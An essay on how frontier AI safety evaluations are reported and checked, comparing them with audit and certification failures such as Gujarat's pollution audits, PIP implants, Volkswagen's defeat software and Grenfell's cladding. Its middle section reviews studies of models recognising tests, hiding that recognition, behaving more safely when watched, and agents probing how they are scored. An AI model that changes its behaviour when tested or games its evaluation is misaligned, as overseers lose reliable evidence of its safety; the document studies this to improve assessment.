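Outsiders could repeat many AI tests in hours or days, rather than only audit the records, if they had the materials. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) looked for those materials in three of the most detailed company reports of spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests that McCaslin had helped to write. There were seven criteria that no report met. All three reports lacked an example question, a full account of the elicitation, and a concrete statement of what result would have overturned the company's conclusion.

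The test format and the scores chosen for comparison can change what a reader concludes from a safety report. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a test about troubleshooting virology experiments, using an easier format in which the model picks a single correct answer. When the test's makers used the format they recommend, in which the model has to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had named its format, and the makers published their recommendation only afterwards, but a reader of OpenAI's report would have missed the improvement from o1 to o3. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three.

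*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their main model. The average score was 40.69. Twelve companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four published tests of risks when they released the model. Only IBM gave outsiders the code and prompts to repeat its risk tests.

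The average had been 58 in 2024, but the two figures are not really comparable. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, kept only nine unchanged, and tightened several of the others. In 2024 every company had submitted its own report, often with information it had never published before, while in 2025 the researchers had to compile reports for six of the 13 companies themselves. Disclosure did decline in some cases, though. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

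Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) was still reporting on the transparency index's third edition in October 2026. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is newer. According to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), no company scored above C+ in its July 2026 edition. The Safety Index grades companies' safety efforts more generally, so it doesn't update the transparency score.

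Set beside the records that GLP requires, the gaps in what companies disclose look like this:

| Record in a GLP study | Counterpart in an AI safety test | What companies disclose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study plan, signed in advance | Test protocol and reason for the threshold | Almost never published for red-team exercises | Vishwarupe and colleagues |
| Description of the method | Full details of elicitation | Missing from all three reports | Reed and colleagues |
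| Raw data | Transcript and score for each prompt | Usually a summary statistic | Vishwarupe and colleagues |
| Checks for contamination | Overlap between training data and test questions | No adequate disclosure by any of 13 companies | Wan and colleagues |

Vishwarupe and colleagues use the term "evidential inversion" for the way safety evidence gets harder to check as the stakes rise. Image recognition researchers commonly release their code, their model and a fixed test set. Companies tend to release a summary score for safety benchmarks and a prose account of red-team exercises without the protocol. They tend to release nothing that would let a reader trace their conclusions about systemic risk to a method.

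The transparency index supports only part of this argument. Companies were three times as likely to publish capability tests as risk tests, but they rarely made either kind repeatable. Only two of the 13 companies published the code and prompts for their capability tests, and only one did for its risk tests. So the problem may be less an inversion than a general habit of withholding materials, which does more harm when the claim concerns safety. Some of the secrecy is justified, because prompts that get weapons advice out of a model are dangerous to publish.

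Outsiders cannot repeat the important tests even when a company is fairly open. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, it published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK's AI Security Institute and a centre at the Alan Turing Institute published evaluations. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this the most cooperative disclosure currently observable. But Anthropic redacted key sections of the risk assessment and relied heavily on its own unpublished methods.

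### A smaller claim when nobody can check the evidence

Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, to require authors to list every safety claim in a paper and choose one of three tiers of disclosure for each. In the public tier, anyone can get the materials needed to rerun the test, and the claim is treated as an ordinary result. In the controlled tier, for material that could help attackers, a confidential panel examines the evidence and publishes a short statement on whether it supports the claim. A supported claim then counts as strong but qualified. In the restricted tier, even the panel cannot see the evidence. The authors may mention the result as background, but they may not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release.

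This last rule is central to the proposal. Authors can still keep test details secret, but they must then draw a weaker conclusion. For example, a company that couldn't show anyone its nerve agent test could report only that it had run the test, not that its model gives no meaningful help with nerve agents.

Vishwarupe and colleagues invent a case to show how the controlled tier would work. In it, researchers claim that a model stayed below a danger threshold on 2,400 secret prompts. The panel finds the claim adequately supported but lists three caveats that an ordinary company report would probably leave out: the testers gave the model no agent tools, they did not check whether it recognised that it was being tested, and the automated judge disagreed with most human graders on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample. If that rate held for the full set, about 190 verdicts would be in doubt, which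 could easily matter for a model close to the threshold.

The most serious objection concerns misuse. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators could cause harm by misusing or leaking details about particular pathogens or weaknesses in safeguards. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that medical ethics boards and reviewers of classified research already handle dangerous or private material. Their panel would consist of academics without ties to the company, staff of government AI institutes and some independent evaluators. Members would work in a secure environment, keep no local copies and leave a log of what they opened. These measures lower the risk of a leak but don't remove it. Vishwarupe and colleagues also expect some weapons tests to be too sensitive even for the panel. Under their rule, a company with excellent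 secret evidence would then be no better off than a company with none. Governments could avoid most such cases by giving reviewers security clearance, which would move the evidence into the controlled tier.

Companies also want to protect trade secrets, and their elicitation methods may be valuable to competitors. Confidential review answers much of this objection, and chemical companies already give regulators far more than they publish. For details that must be kept from the public, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends narrowly defined redactions. IBM, which scored 95 on the transparency index, shows that a company can disclose nearly everything and stay in business, but it sells fairly small models to other companies and probably has less to lose than the makers of the most capable ones. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' own industry body, supports some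 disclosure. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* recommends that reports disclose the main methods, the models tested and the expertise of any human participants.

The burden looks modest. Most authors would spend minutes confirming that they make no safety claim, and the rest might need several hours. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate 40 to 60 hours of panel time per paper and would start with at most five papers a year. But nobody has tried the scheme, and five papers would cover very few of the industry's claims.

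Companies could also avoid the conference. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies value the legitimacy of peer review, and that refusing to show evidence even in confidence is itself informative. This reply is weaker than the others, because companies make their most important safety claims in reports they publish themselves when they release a model. A regulator or a large customer would have to adopt the same rule to cover those reports.

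The list of claims also could not replace GLP's signed study plan, because authors would write it after they knew their results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI tests, includes a remedy that keeps the plan secret. Before the test, the company publishes a hash of its plan, a short string of characters computed from the file. The hash reveals nothing useful about the plan, but changing even one letter of the plan would produce a different hash. A reviewer who later sees the plan can confirm that the company did not change the pass mark after seeing the score.

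### Hidden test questions

Some secrecy makes a test better, because a model can't have memorised questions it has never seen. Refusal tests need hidden prompts more than dangerous-capability tests do, unless a developer deliberately trains a model to fail the known questions in a capability test. A model that has learned to refuse the particular prompts in a refusal test looks safer than it is. Memorising the answers to a capability test makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which errs towards caution.

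If a test's questions are hidden, outsiders can't check them for faults and have to trust whoever wrote them. Chouldechova and colleagues could show that a set of supposedly harmful requests included innocent ones about dating apps only because they could read the requests. Outsiders would have the same difficulty with the 33-question test of bioweapons knowledge in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. Reed and colleagues point out that a single example, redacted if necessary, would have shown readers whether the test was about recalling facts or planning an attack, while revealing little sensitive information.

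SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that tests what AI models can do in biology, uses both kinds of question. It keeps a set of tasks that it shares with no outside body and regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on its other tasks. A much higher score on the shared tasks suggests that the model has seen them before. The comparison needs a lot of questions, however. Suppose a model gets 80% on 50 shared questions and 70% on 50 hidden ones of equal difficulty. The standard uncertainty of the difference is

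√(0.8 × 0.2/50 + 0.7 × 0.3/50) ≈ 0.086

or 8.6 percentage points, so a gap of 10 points could easily be chance. With 200 questions of each kind the uncertainty would be 4.3 points, and the same gap would be fairly good evidence of a leak. Experts have to write and check every one of those questions, which is expensive in a field like virology.

In NIST's AI Technology Evaluation programme, a neutral body holds the hidden test data. NIST launched the programme in July with three tests and results from a single model (NIST, 2026). The tests concern quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics data and events in video. Outside experts can contribute a task and a dataset that nobody else has. NIST will run models on them and publish the scores with their uncertainty. It hopes to reach hundreds of tasks eventually. NIST warns in its *FAQs* that results on the present few tasks may not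 carry over to others and that a published score is not an endorsement.

The design would need several changes before it could support a claim about dangerous capabilities. Participation is voluntary, so a developer who expects a bad result can decline to take part. NIST plans security for sensitive but unclassified data, which rules out tests built on classified knowledge of weapons. The programme also gives every model the same task and metric, which works better for comparing models than for finding the most that one model can do. Finally, questions stay hidden only if the tester controls the computers that run the model, because a developer running it on its own servers can record every question the first time anyone asks it.

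A neutral body still has to let somebody check its questions. It could retire and publish some of them after each round, so that outsiders could look for wrong answers and broken tasks while the rest stayed secret. Retired questions about weapons may still be too dangerous to publish, so reviewers with clearance would have to read them instead, much as Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) inspectors read a laboratory's archive.

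## Experiments on auditors' incentives and on models that recognise tests

Complete records and hidden questions help less if the assessor wants the product to pass, or if the product behaves better during testing. Researchers have studied the first problem through experiments at factories in India and the second through experiments on language models.

### Gujarat's pollution audits

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered plants with a high potential to pollute to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, took air and water samples, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The written safeguards appeared strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than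 three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification.

Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, concluded that auditors were often not taking all the samples. They worked with the regulator to run a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible plants, most of them textile plants, in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a reformed audit system and left the other 240 under the old one.

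| Feature | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | The researchers assign one at random |
| Payment | The plant pays whatever it negotiates | A central pool pays a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor | Very little oversight | Engineers re-measure a random 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay ranges from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |

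Staff from engineering colleges took the repeat measurements, which Duflo and colleagues call backchecks. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and sampled the same pollutants in the same places by the same methods. In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the backchecks earned the top rate. Late that year, the colleges also backchecked a sample of plants still audited under the old system, without warning their auditors.

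The clearest evidence of false reporting came from readings of particles in boiler smoke, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the limit, and 73% of their readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. Only 19% of the backchecks fell in that band, and 59% were over the limit. If plants had been cleaning up just enough to comply, the backchecks would have clustered there too. The backchecks also found more very low readings than the auditors did, so some auditors apparently wrote down a number just under the limit even for clean plants, because that was cheaper than measuring.

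Under the reform, the share of auditors' particle readings in the band fell to 39%, still well above the 14% in the backchecks. Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the backchecks did. The reform cut this excess by 23 points, or about 80%.

These figures put a rough upper limit on the share of passes that were correct. Under the old system, about 56% of backcheck readings were within the limit, but auditors reported about 85% as compliant. Even if they passed every compliant reading, no more than two-thirds of their passes were correct. The same calculation for the reformed system gives a ceiling of about 92%.

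Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the reformed system. The improvement therefore didn't come only from better auditors joining the scheme.

About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the others. Most of the fall was in water pollution. Several plants under the old system had extremely high readings, which Duflo and colleagues believe were genuine. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance.

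The dirtiest plants accounted for the reduction, probably because of how the regulator punished violations. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where the reading was over ten times the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour where a bad report had serious consequences. Similarly, an accurate AI evaluation would presumably do little to reduce risk if nobody acted on a bad result.

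### A package of reforms, and something to measure again

The reformed plants got every change except the accuracy bonus at the same time, so the experiment cannot show how much each of those changes contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the changes separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. An auditor could take a higher fee and still report false readings if nobody checked them. Backchecks would be a weak incentive if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired.

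When the bonus began, reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants, interrupting a steady decline. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but nobody randomised its introduction, and something else that happened at the same time might have caused the jump. AI developers now largely choose their own assessors. A regulator that assigned assessors instead could not count on that step alone to cut false passes by 80%.

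The experiment also depended on measurements that someone else could repeat. Emissions vary from day to day, so a single disagreement between an auditor's reading and a backcheck proves little, but hundreds of paired readings revealed a consistent bias. The law limited the same concentrations that the engineers measured, so construct validity was not in question.

Assessors could backcheck a model's refusal rate on fixed prompts in the same way. But "low risk to critical infrastructure" has no agreed measurand, and two teams' scores for a dangerous capability may differ only because they elicited it differently. Frontier AI also has too few results to detect clustering. Duflo and colleagues could detect it because hundreds of plants faced the same limits, whereas there are only a few AI developers and each sets its own.

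Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could switch on its pollution controls for the day. Unannounced backchecks help with this problem in factories, but they help less with a language model, which may be able to recognise a test from the request itself.

### Can models tell a test from real use?

Test recognition means that a product or model detects a test and behaves differently, as Volkswagen's emissions software did. AI researchers usually measure the detection, which they call evaluation awareness, separately from the change in behaviour. The term doesn't imply consciousness.

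The simplest way to test whether a model recognises tests is to ask it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 746 transcripts of conversations and coding sessions to 12 models. Of these transcripts, 413 came from tests and 333 from real use. After each one, they asked the model up to five questions, such as whether a user or a grader was likely to receive the answer. They scored the models by AUROC, which is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. A model that guesses scores 0.5, and one that sorts the transcripts perfectly scores 1.

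The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested scored higher than the company's older ones. All three companies have since released stronger models, which may well score higher.

The scores were biased by which model wrote the transcript. This explained 11% of their variation, and transcripts written by Claude models generally looked more like real use, whichever model was judging. Questions that worked well for one model could also understate another's ability by up to 0.08. Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they consider the possibility unprompted or act on it.

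Some of models' apparent ability to recognise tests is only sensitivity to format. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured how well 37 open models, which anyone can download, could tell tests from real use. The models had up to 32 billion parameters. The best scored 0.714 on 500 chat transcripts, compared with 0.819 for people in earlier research, and 13 of the 37 did not clearly beat guessing. Nayan and colleagues then used a set of prompts that included real use with exam-style formatting and tests with casual wording. The best score fell to 0.622, and Gemma 2 9B, which had been sorting the prompts mostly by their layout, dropped from 0.676 to 0.508.

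Test designers can use such measurements to make their tests more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) simulated coding sessions in which a model worked as a research assistant inside an AI company. On ordinary tasks, Claude models could barely distinguish these sessions from UK AISI's own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The most accurate model, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time when picking the simulated session from a pair of one simulated and one real session, compared with 50% for guessing.

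The models still recognised simulations that gave them a chance to sabotage safety research, and their explanations often mentioned the high stakes. The task looked unusual even though the setting had been made realistic. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* similarly reports that open models' recognition of tests depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the scenario was.

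### Recognition that a model does not mention

Developers often count how many times a model mentions, without being asked, that it might be in a test. In the sabotage simulations, with reasoning switched on, the Opus 4.5 preview did so in 17.1% of cases and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3%. These counts are at best a lower limit on recognition, and they can fall while recognition rises. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite UK AISI's comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6. When UK AISI asked after each interaction, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but it mentioned being tested unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%.

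Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared six open models' written mentions of being tested with their internal activity. In every model, a simple classifier could use this activity to separate test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But when each model answered 1,000 prompts from an honesty test three times, at least 93.9% of its answers contained no sign that it recognised the test. The correlation between the internal signal and what the model wrote was below 0.19, and for most of the models it was no stronger than for a random direction in their internal activity.

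Donnelly and colleagues tested whether an assessor could tell from a model's internal activity alone whether it had recognised a test. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, and to avoid mentioning tests in its reasoning. The sign showed which prompts the model had recognised as tests. They then tried ten simple classifiers and two other kinds of tool for interpreting internal activity, without giving any of them information about what the sign meant.

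None of the tools could reliably predict when the sign would appear. A model trained to hide its recognition may differ from one that does so naturally, but Donnelly and colleagues consider their model an easy case in several respects, because it relied on conspicuous clues. An assessor therefore can't yet count on these tools to certify that a model mistook a test for real use.

### Does recognition change behaviour?

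A model could recognise every test and still behave the same way, so researchers have tried changing the recognition itself. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, did this with three open models of about 32 billion parameters. They collected passages in which a model's reasoning mentioned being tested, and trained a classifier to pick out the matching internal activity. They then edited the model's weights to strengthen or weaken that activity. On 100 harmful requests, Qwen3-32B's mentions of testing fell from 13% to zero with the weakening edit and rose to 64% with the strengthening edit.

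They measured the effect on 150 harmful tasks, such as forging a Stanford University transcript. Each model could carry out a task by calling a simple tool.

| Model | Tasks carried out, unedited | Recognition lowered | Recognition raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |

With 150 tasks, each figure has a standard uncertainty of about 2 to 4 percentage points, so the smaller changes could be due to chance. The larger changes go in different directions, so an assessor couldn't correct for them with a single adjustment. Qwen3-32B carried out twice as many harmful tasks when its recognition of tests was low, so an ordinary test would make it look safer than it is. The other two models were more likely to do harm when their recognition was high, perhaps because a test has no real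 victims.

There are reasons for caution, though. Abdelnabi and Salem saw no significant change in compliance on two other sets of harmful requests, and they built the tool-based tasks partly because the judge on those sets might have missed partial compliance. They also acknowledge that reasoning about tests is mixed with other reasoning, such as whether a scenario is hypothetical. An edit that changes one probably changes the other.

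*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) suggests one explanation for the different directions. On the 55 safety-test items that provoked the most recognition in Qwen3-32B, compliance was 24 to 46 percentage points higher when the model's reasoning treated a request as a test of ability than when it treated the request as a test of safety. These items are not typical, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere.

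Nayan and colleagues changed only the framing of 200 harmful requests and left the models unedited. Across 35 open models, average compliance was 18.0% for the plain requests. It fell to 13.2% when the models were told that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when they were told that the situation was real. The first drop fits the concern that models behave better when tested, but the second, larger drop does not. Both notices may simply have made the models more careful.

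Only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and framing showed a statistically significant effect, but some of those effects were large. Calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 points. The number of significant effects also depended on the choice of judge, since a simple keyword search in the same experiment found only one.

Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) added statements about being tested to the reasoning of open models, or removed such statements. According to Donnelly and colleagues, this had at most a small effect on the models' answers. The experiment tests fairly directly whether the statements themselves matter, but it provides less evidence about recognition that a model never puts into words. Bharadwaj describes contrary evidence from a study by the AI interpretability company Goodfire and UK AISI, in which newer open models mentioned tests more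 often and this inflated their safety scores.

The evidence on frontier models comes mostly from their developers. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an Anthropic experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that suppressing recognition of tests in a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, made it more cooperative with misuse but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation.

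Models may pay attention to how a test works as well as to whether they are being tested. METR (August 2026) reported that in July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation tried to find out how they were being scored.

### What a pass is worth when the model may recognise the test

A backcheck like Gujarat's would catch an AI assessor who invented results, but not a model that behaves well because it recognises the test. The model would probably recognise the second team's test too and behave just as well again, so assessors have to deal with this problem separately.

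One option is to edit the model so that it recognises tests less, then repeat the test and see whether the verdict changes. If a regulator allowed models to carry out at most 30% of Abdelnabi and Salem's harmful tasks, Qwen3-32B would pass unedited and fail after the edit. QwQ-32B would go from a fail to a pass, although its change is small enough to be chance. A changed verdict shouldn't support a certificate until somebody has found out why it changed, while an unchanged one is more reassuring, provided that the edit did lower recognition. Outside assessors would need access to the model's internals to make the edit. A weaker option is to publish a recognition score beside each safety result, as Li and colleagues recommend.

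Souly and colleagues' results show how such a score can limit a conclusion. They found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models they tested, but the Claude models could tell the sabotage scenarios from real use. A model that sabotages research only when it is confident nobody will catch it could therefore have passed. Souly and colleagues argue in partial defence that if the same high-stakes tasks came up in real use, the model would probably suspect a test there too and behave the same way. This may hold for today's models, but it depends on real use giving the model no better evidence that it is real than the test scenarios do.

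Reporting no result is sometimes the honest choice. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for withholding the full results of three extreme scenarios meant to tempt Claude Haiku 4.5 into blackmail, attempted murder or framing somebody for a crime. The model often stated that it was in a test, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to be representative.

In tests of dangerous capabilities, a model that completes a task without cheating has the ability, whether or not it recognised the test. A model that doesn't complete the task may lack the ability, or it may have recognised the test and held back. In tests of behaviour, even misbehaviour is ambiguous, because the model may have detected a simulation and assumed that nobody would get hurt.

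## Case reports of certified products that failed

Long before language models, products passed tests and then behaved differently in use. Some certifiers tested the wrong version of a product or never looked at the product. Inquiries, courts and researchers have investigated five such failures closely enough to show what went wrong between setting the requirement and issuing the certificate.

### PIP breast implants

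The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone gel breast implants and hired the German certification company TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in 1997. It certified the implant design in March 2004, after the EU moved breast implants into the highest risk class. The design file named a gel from one approved supplier, NuSil, but PIP had been filling many implants with its own unapproved gel since October 2002.

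French health inspectors discovered the substitution in March 2010. The implants could rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation, so the health ministry advised women to have them removed. DW reports in *ECJ rules against woman given faulty breast implants* that the scandal affected about 300,000 women in 65 countries.

No step in the assessment compared a finished implant with the design file. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), TÜV Rheinland made eight announced visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008 but never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an examination of the implants. TÜV Rheinland says in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that its role was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test final products, and that the criminal courts found it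 to be a victim of PIP's fraud.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, and the German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law required of a notified body. The Court ruled that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read business records. But it must be alert and, if there is evidence that a device may not meet the requirements, take all the steps necessary to do its job. The Court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but that national law determines when patients can claim compensation from them. Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim.

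French judges found that the auditors had been close to evidence that PIP was using unapproved gel. In 2004, PIP made about 20,000 implants, as many as in the previous three years together, but bought no NuSil gel. *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, records that PIP removed the unapproved gel from its purchasing database but never falsified the NuSil figures. The auditors had checked the purchasing department, and could have compared NuSil purchases with implant production or asked NuSil how much gel it had delivered. PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming, so an unannounced visit would have exposed it.

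TÜV Rheinland argued that the comparison was difficult because an auditor would have had to pick out one gel among many raw materials and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. In its view, this made sense only if there was already reason for suspicion. The argument has some force, but it does not apply to a year in which no gel was purchased. The Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV Rheinland had breached its duties. It sent the question of compensation to another court because the lower court had held the company responsible for implants going back to 2001, before the fraud began.

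The lower court's judgment also shows that a claim can depend on exactly what a certificate covers. In *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence admitted 13,456 claimants and turned away 6,205 others, whose documents did not establish that they had received the certified model. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) reports two further French rulings in 2024 that the certifier could be held liable.

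The EU changed its rules to cover what the auditors had missed. The Commission's 2013 recommendation set benchmarks for unannounced audits because notified bodies were interpreting the existing rules differently. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* then made such audits compulsory at least once every five years and required notified bodies to test samples from the factory or the market. For the riskiest devices, notified bodies also check, where appropriate, that the quantity of material matches the number of finished products. A lead auditor should normally handle the same manufacturer for no more than three years in a row.

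Some of these requirements may not last. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would allow unannounced audits only where there is a reason for one, allow surveillance audits every two years where no safety issue has arisen, and end the five-year limit on certificates. The Commission argues that the current rules cost too much and keep useful devices off the market. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Notified body group raises safety concerns about targeted MDR, IVDR revision*, reports that the notified bodies' association objects that the changes together would reduce oversight below its level before the reform. The association's members would lose work, so they are not neutral, but the PIP case supports their objection because the reason to visit PIP was in its accounts and nobody had noticed it. A committee of the European Parliament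 adopted its position on the proposal on 3 December 2026, and the full Parliament is expected to vote in mid-December, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*.

An AI assessor who reads a developer's safety procedures and tests the model the developer supplies is in much the same position as PIP's auditors, because customers may be using a different version. The assessor could buy access anonymously and compare that model's behaviour with the tested one's, or check a digital fingerprint of the model's files on the servers that customers use. An equivalent of the gel count could be to compare the computing power a developer has used with what its declared training runs need. If the developer has used far more, the assessor has a reason to ask what the rest was for.

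### Volkswagen's diesel cars

To sell a car model in the United States, a manufacturer needs a certificate of conformity from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The certificate rests largely on the manufacturer's own tests, in which the car follows a fixed driving cycle on rollers in a laboratory. Volkswagen's diesels passed these tests using software that detected test conditions from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and turned the emission controls fully on only under those conditions.

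In 2013 engineers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads, and they published the results in 2014. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the nitrogen oxide limit of 0.043 grams per kilometre, depending on the route, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both Volkswagens met the limit in laboratory tests on rollers. A BMW was at or below the limit on most routes, so the method was not causing the high readings.

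Volkswagen recalled the cars to update their software, but California's regulator tested them again and found that emissions were still too high. The company did not admit what the software did until September 2015, after the regulators had refused to certify its 2016 diesels. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

The laboratory measurement was sound. The instruments were calibrated, and a dozen laboratories running the same cycle would have agreed closely on the same result. That result was misleading because the test relied on the false assumption that a car on rollers behaves like a car on the road. EPA's legal position was that its certificates had never covered these cars. A certificate applies only to cars built as the application describes, and Volkswagen had not disclosed the software.

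Cheating was only part of the problem. Another study in 2014, by the research organisation that had commissioned the American tests, measured 15 new diesel cars from several makers on the road and found that their emissions averaged about seven times the European limit. When the test is a short, gentle driving cycle that the manufacturer knows in advance, it can design the car to do well on that cycle without software that recognises the test.

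European regulators responded by measuring emissions on the road, using a portable instrument on trips that are not fixed second by second. They had begun work on this in 2011, before the scandal, and the limits took effect for new models in 2017. At first, these limits were looser than the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre.

| Stage of the European road test | Multiple of the laboratory limit | Nitrogen oxides allowed (mg/km) |
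|---|---|---|
| New models from September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 |
| Later limit | 1.43 | 114 |
| New models from September 2023 | 1.1 | 88 |

The extra 0.43 and 0.1 are guard bands that allow for the uncertainty of the portable instruments. They favour the manufacturer, because a car can measure above the limit by that margin and still pass. The first multiple also gave manufacturers time to redesign their cars. As the instruments improved, regulators could reduce the margin.

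The equivalent for AI would be to measure models in ordinary use, where there is no test to recognise. This should work for common behaviour, such as giving users false information, but less well for rare dangers. A diesel engine emits nitrogen oxides whenever it runs, so one drive is enough to measure them, whereas a model may get a real opportunity for sabotage, or a request for help with a weapon, only once in millions of conversations. Assessors would still have to create those situations artificially, and the model might recognise them as tests.

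### Grenfell Tower's cladding and insulation

In June 2017, a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the building with insulation and with Arconic's Reynobond 55 PE panels, which were aluminium with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*, published in September 2024, Arconic marketed the panels in Britain using a certificate that the British Board of Agrément (BBA) had issued in January 2008.

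Builders could rivet the panels flat to a wall or have them folded into "cassettes" that hang on rails, as they were at Grenfell. Arconic had tested both forms in 2005. The riveted panel achieved class B, a rating the guidance accepted for tall buildings, but the cassette burned so fiercely that it failed. Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry recap module two the cladding products* reports that Arconic did not tell the BBA about the failed test and supported another fire claim with a test on a fire-retardant version of the panel. The certificate nevertheless appeared to cover all forms of the product.

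The certificate stayed the same after later tests produced worse results. Inside Housing's *How the products used in Grenfell Tower's cladding system were tested* describes further tests in 2013, in which the riveted panel got a C and the cassette an E. Arconic rated both forms E in January 2014 and told its sales teams to stop using the B rating from February. On 23 April, it sent the old certificate to the contractor responsible for Grenfell's cladding without mentioning the change.

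The insulation, most of which was Celotex's RS5000, had similar problems. RS5000 failed a large fire test in February 2014 and passed another in May, after Celotex had added fire-resisting boards at critical points and left them out of its description of the wall. The Inquiry found that the Building Research Establishment, which ran the test, was complicit. Even without the added boards, a pass would have been weak evidence about Grenfell, because the test wall had cement-based cladding, while Grenfell had panels with a plastic core. These large tests apply to a whole wall, so a result does not carry over to a wall with a different layer.

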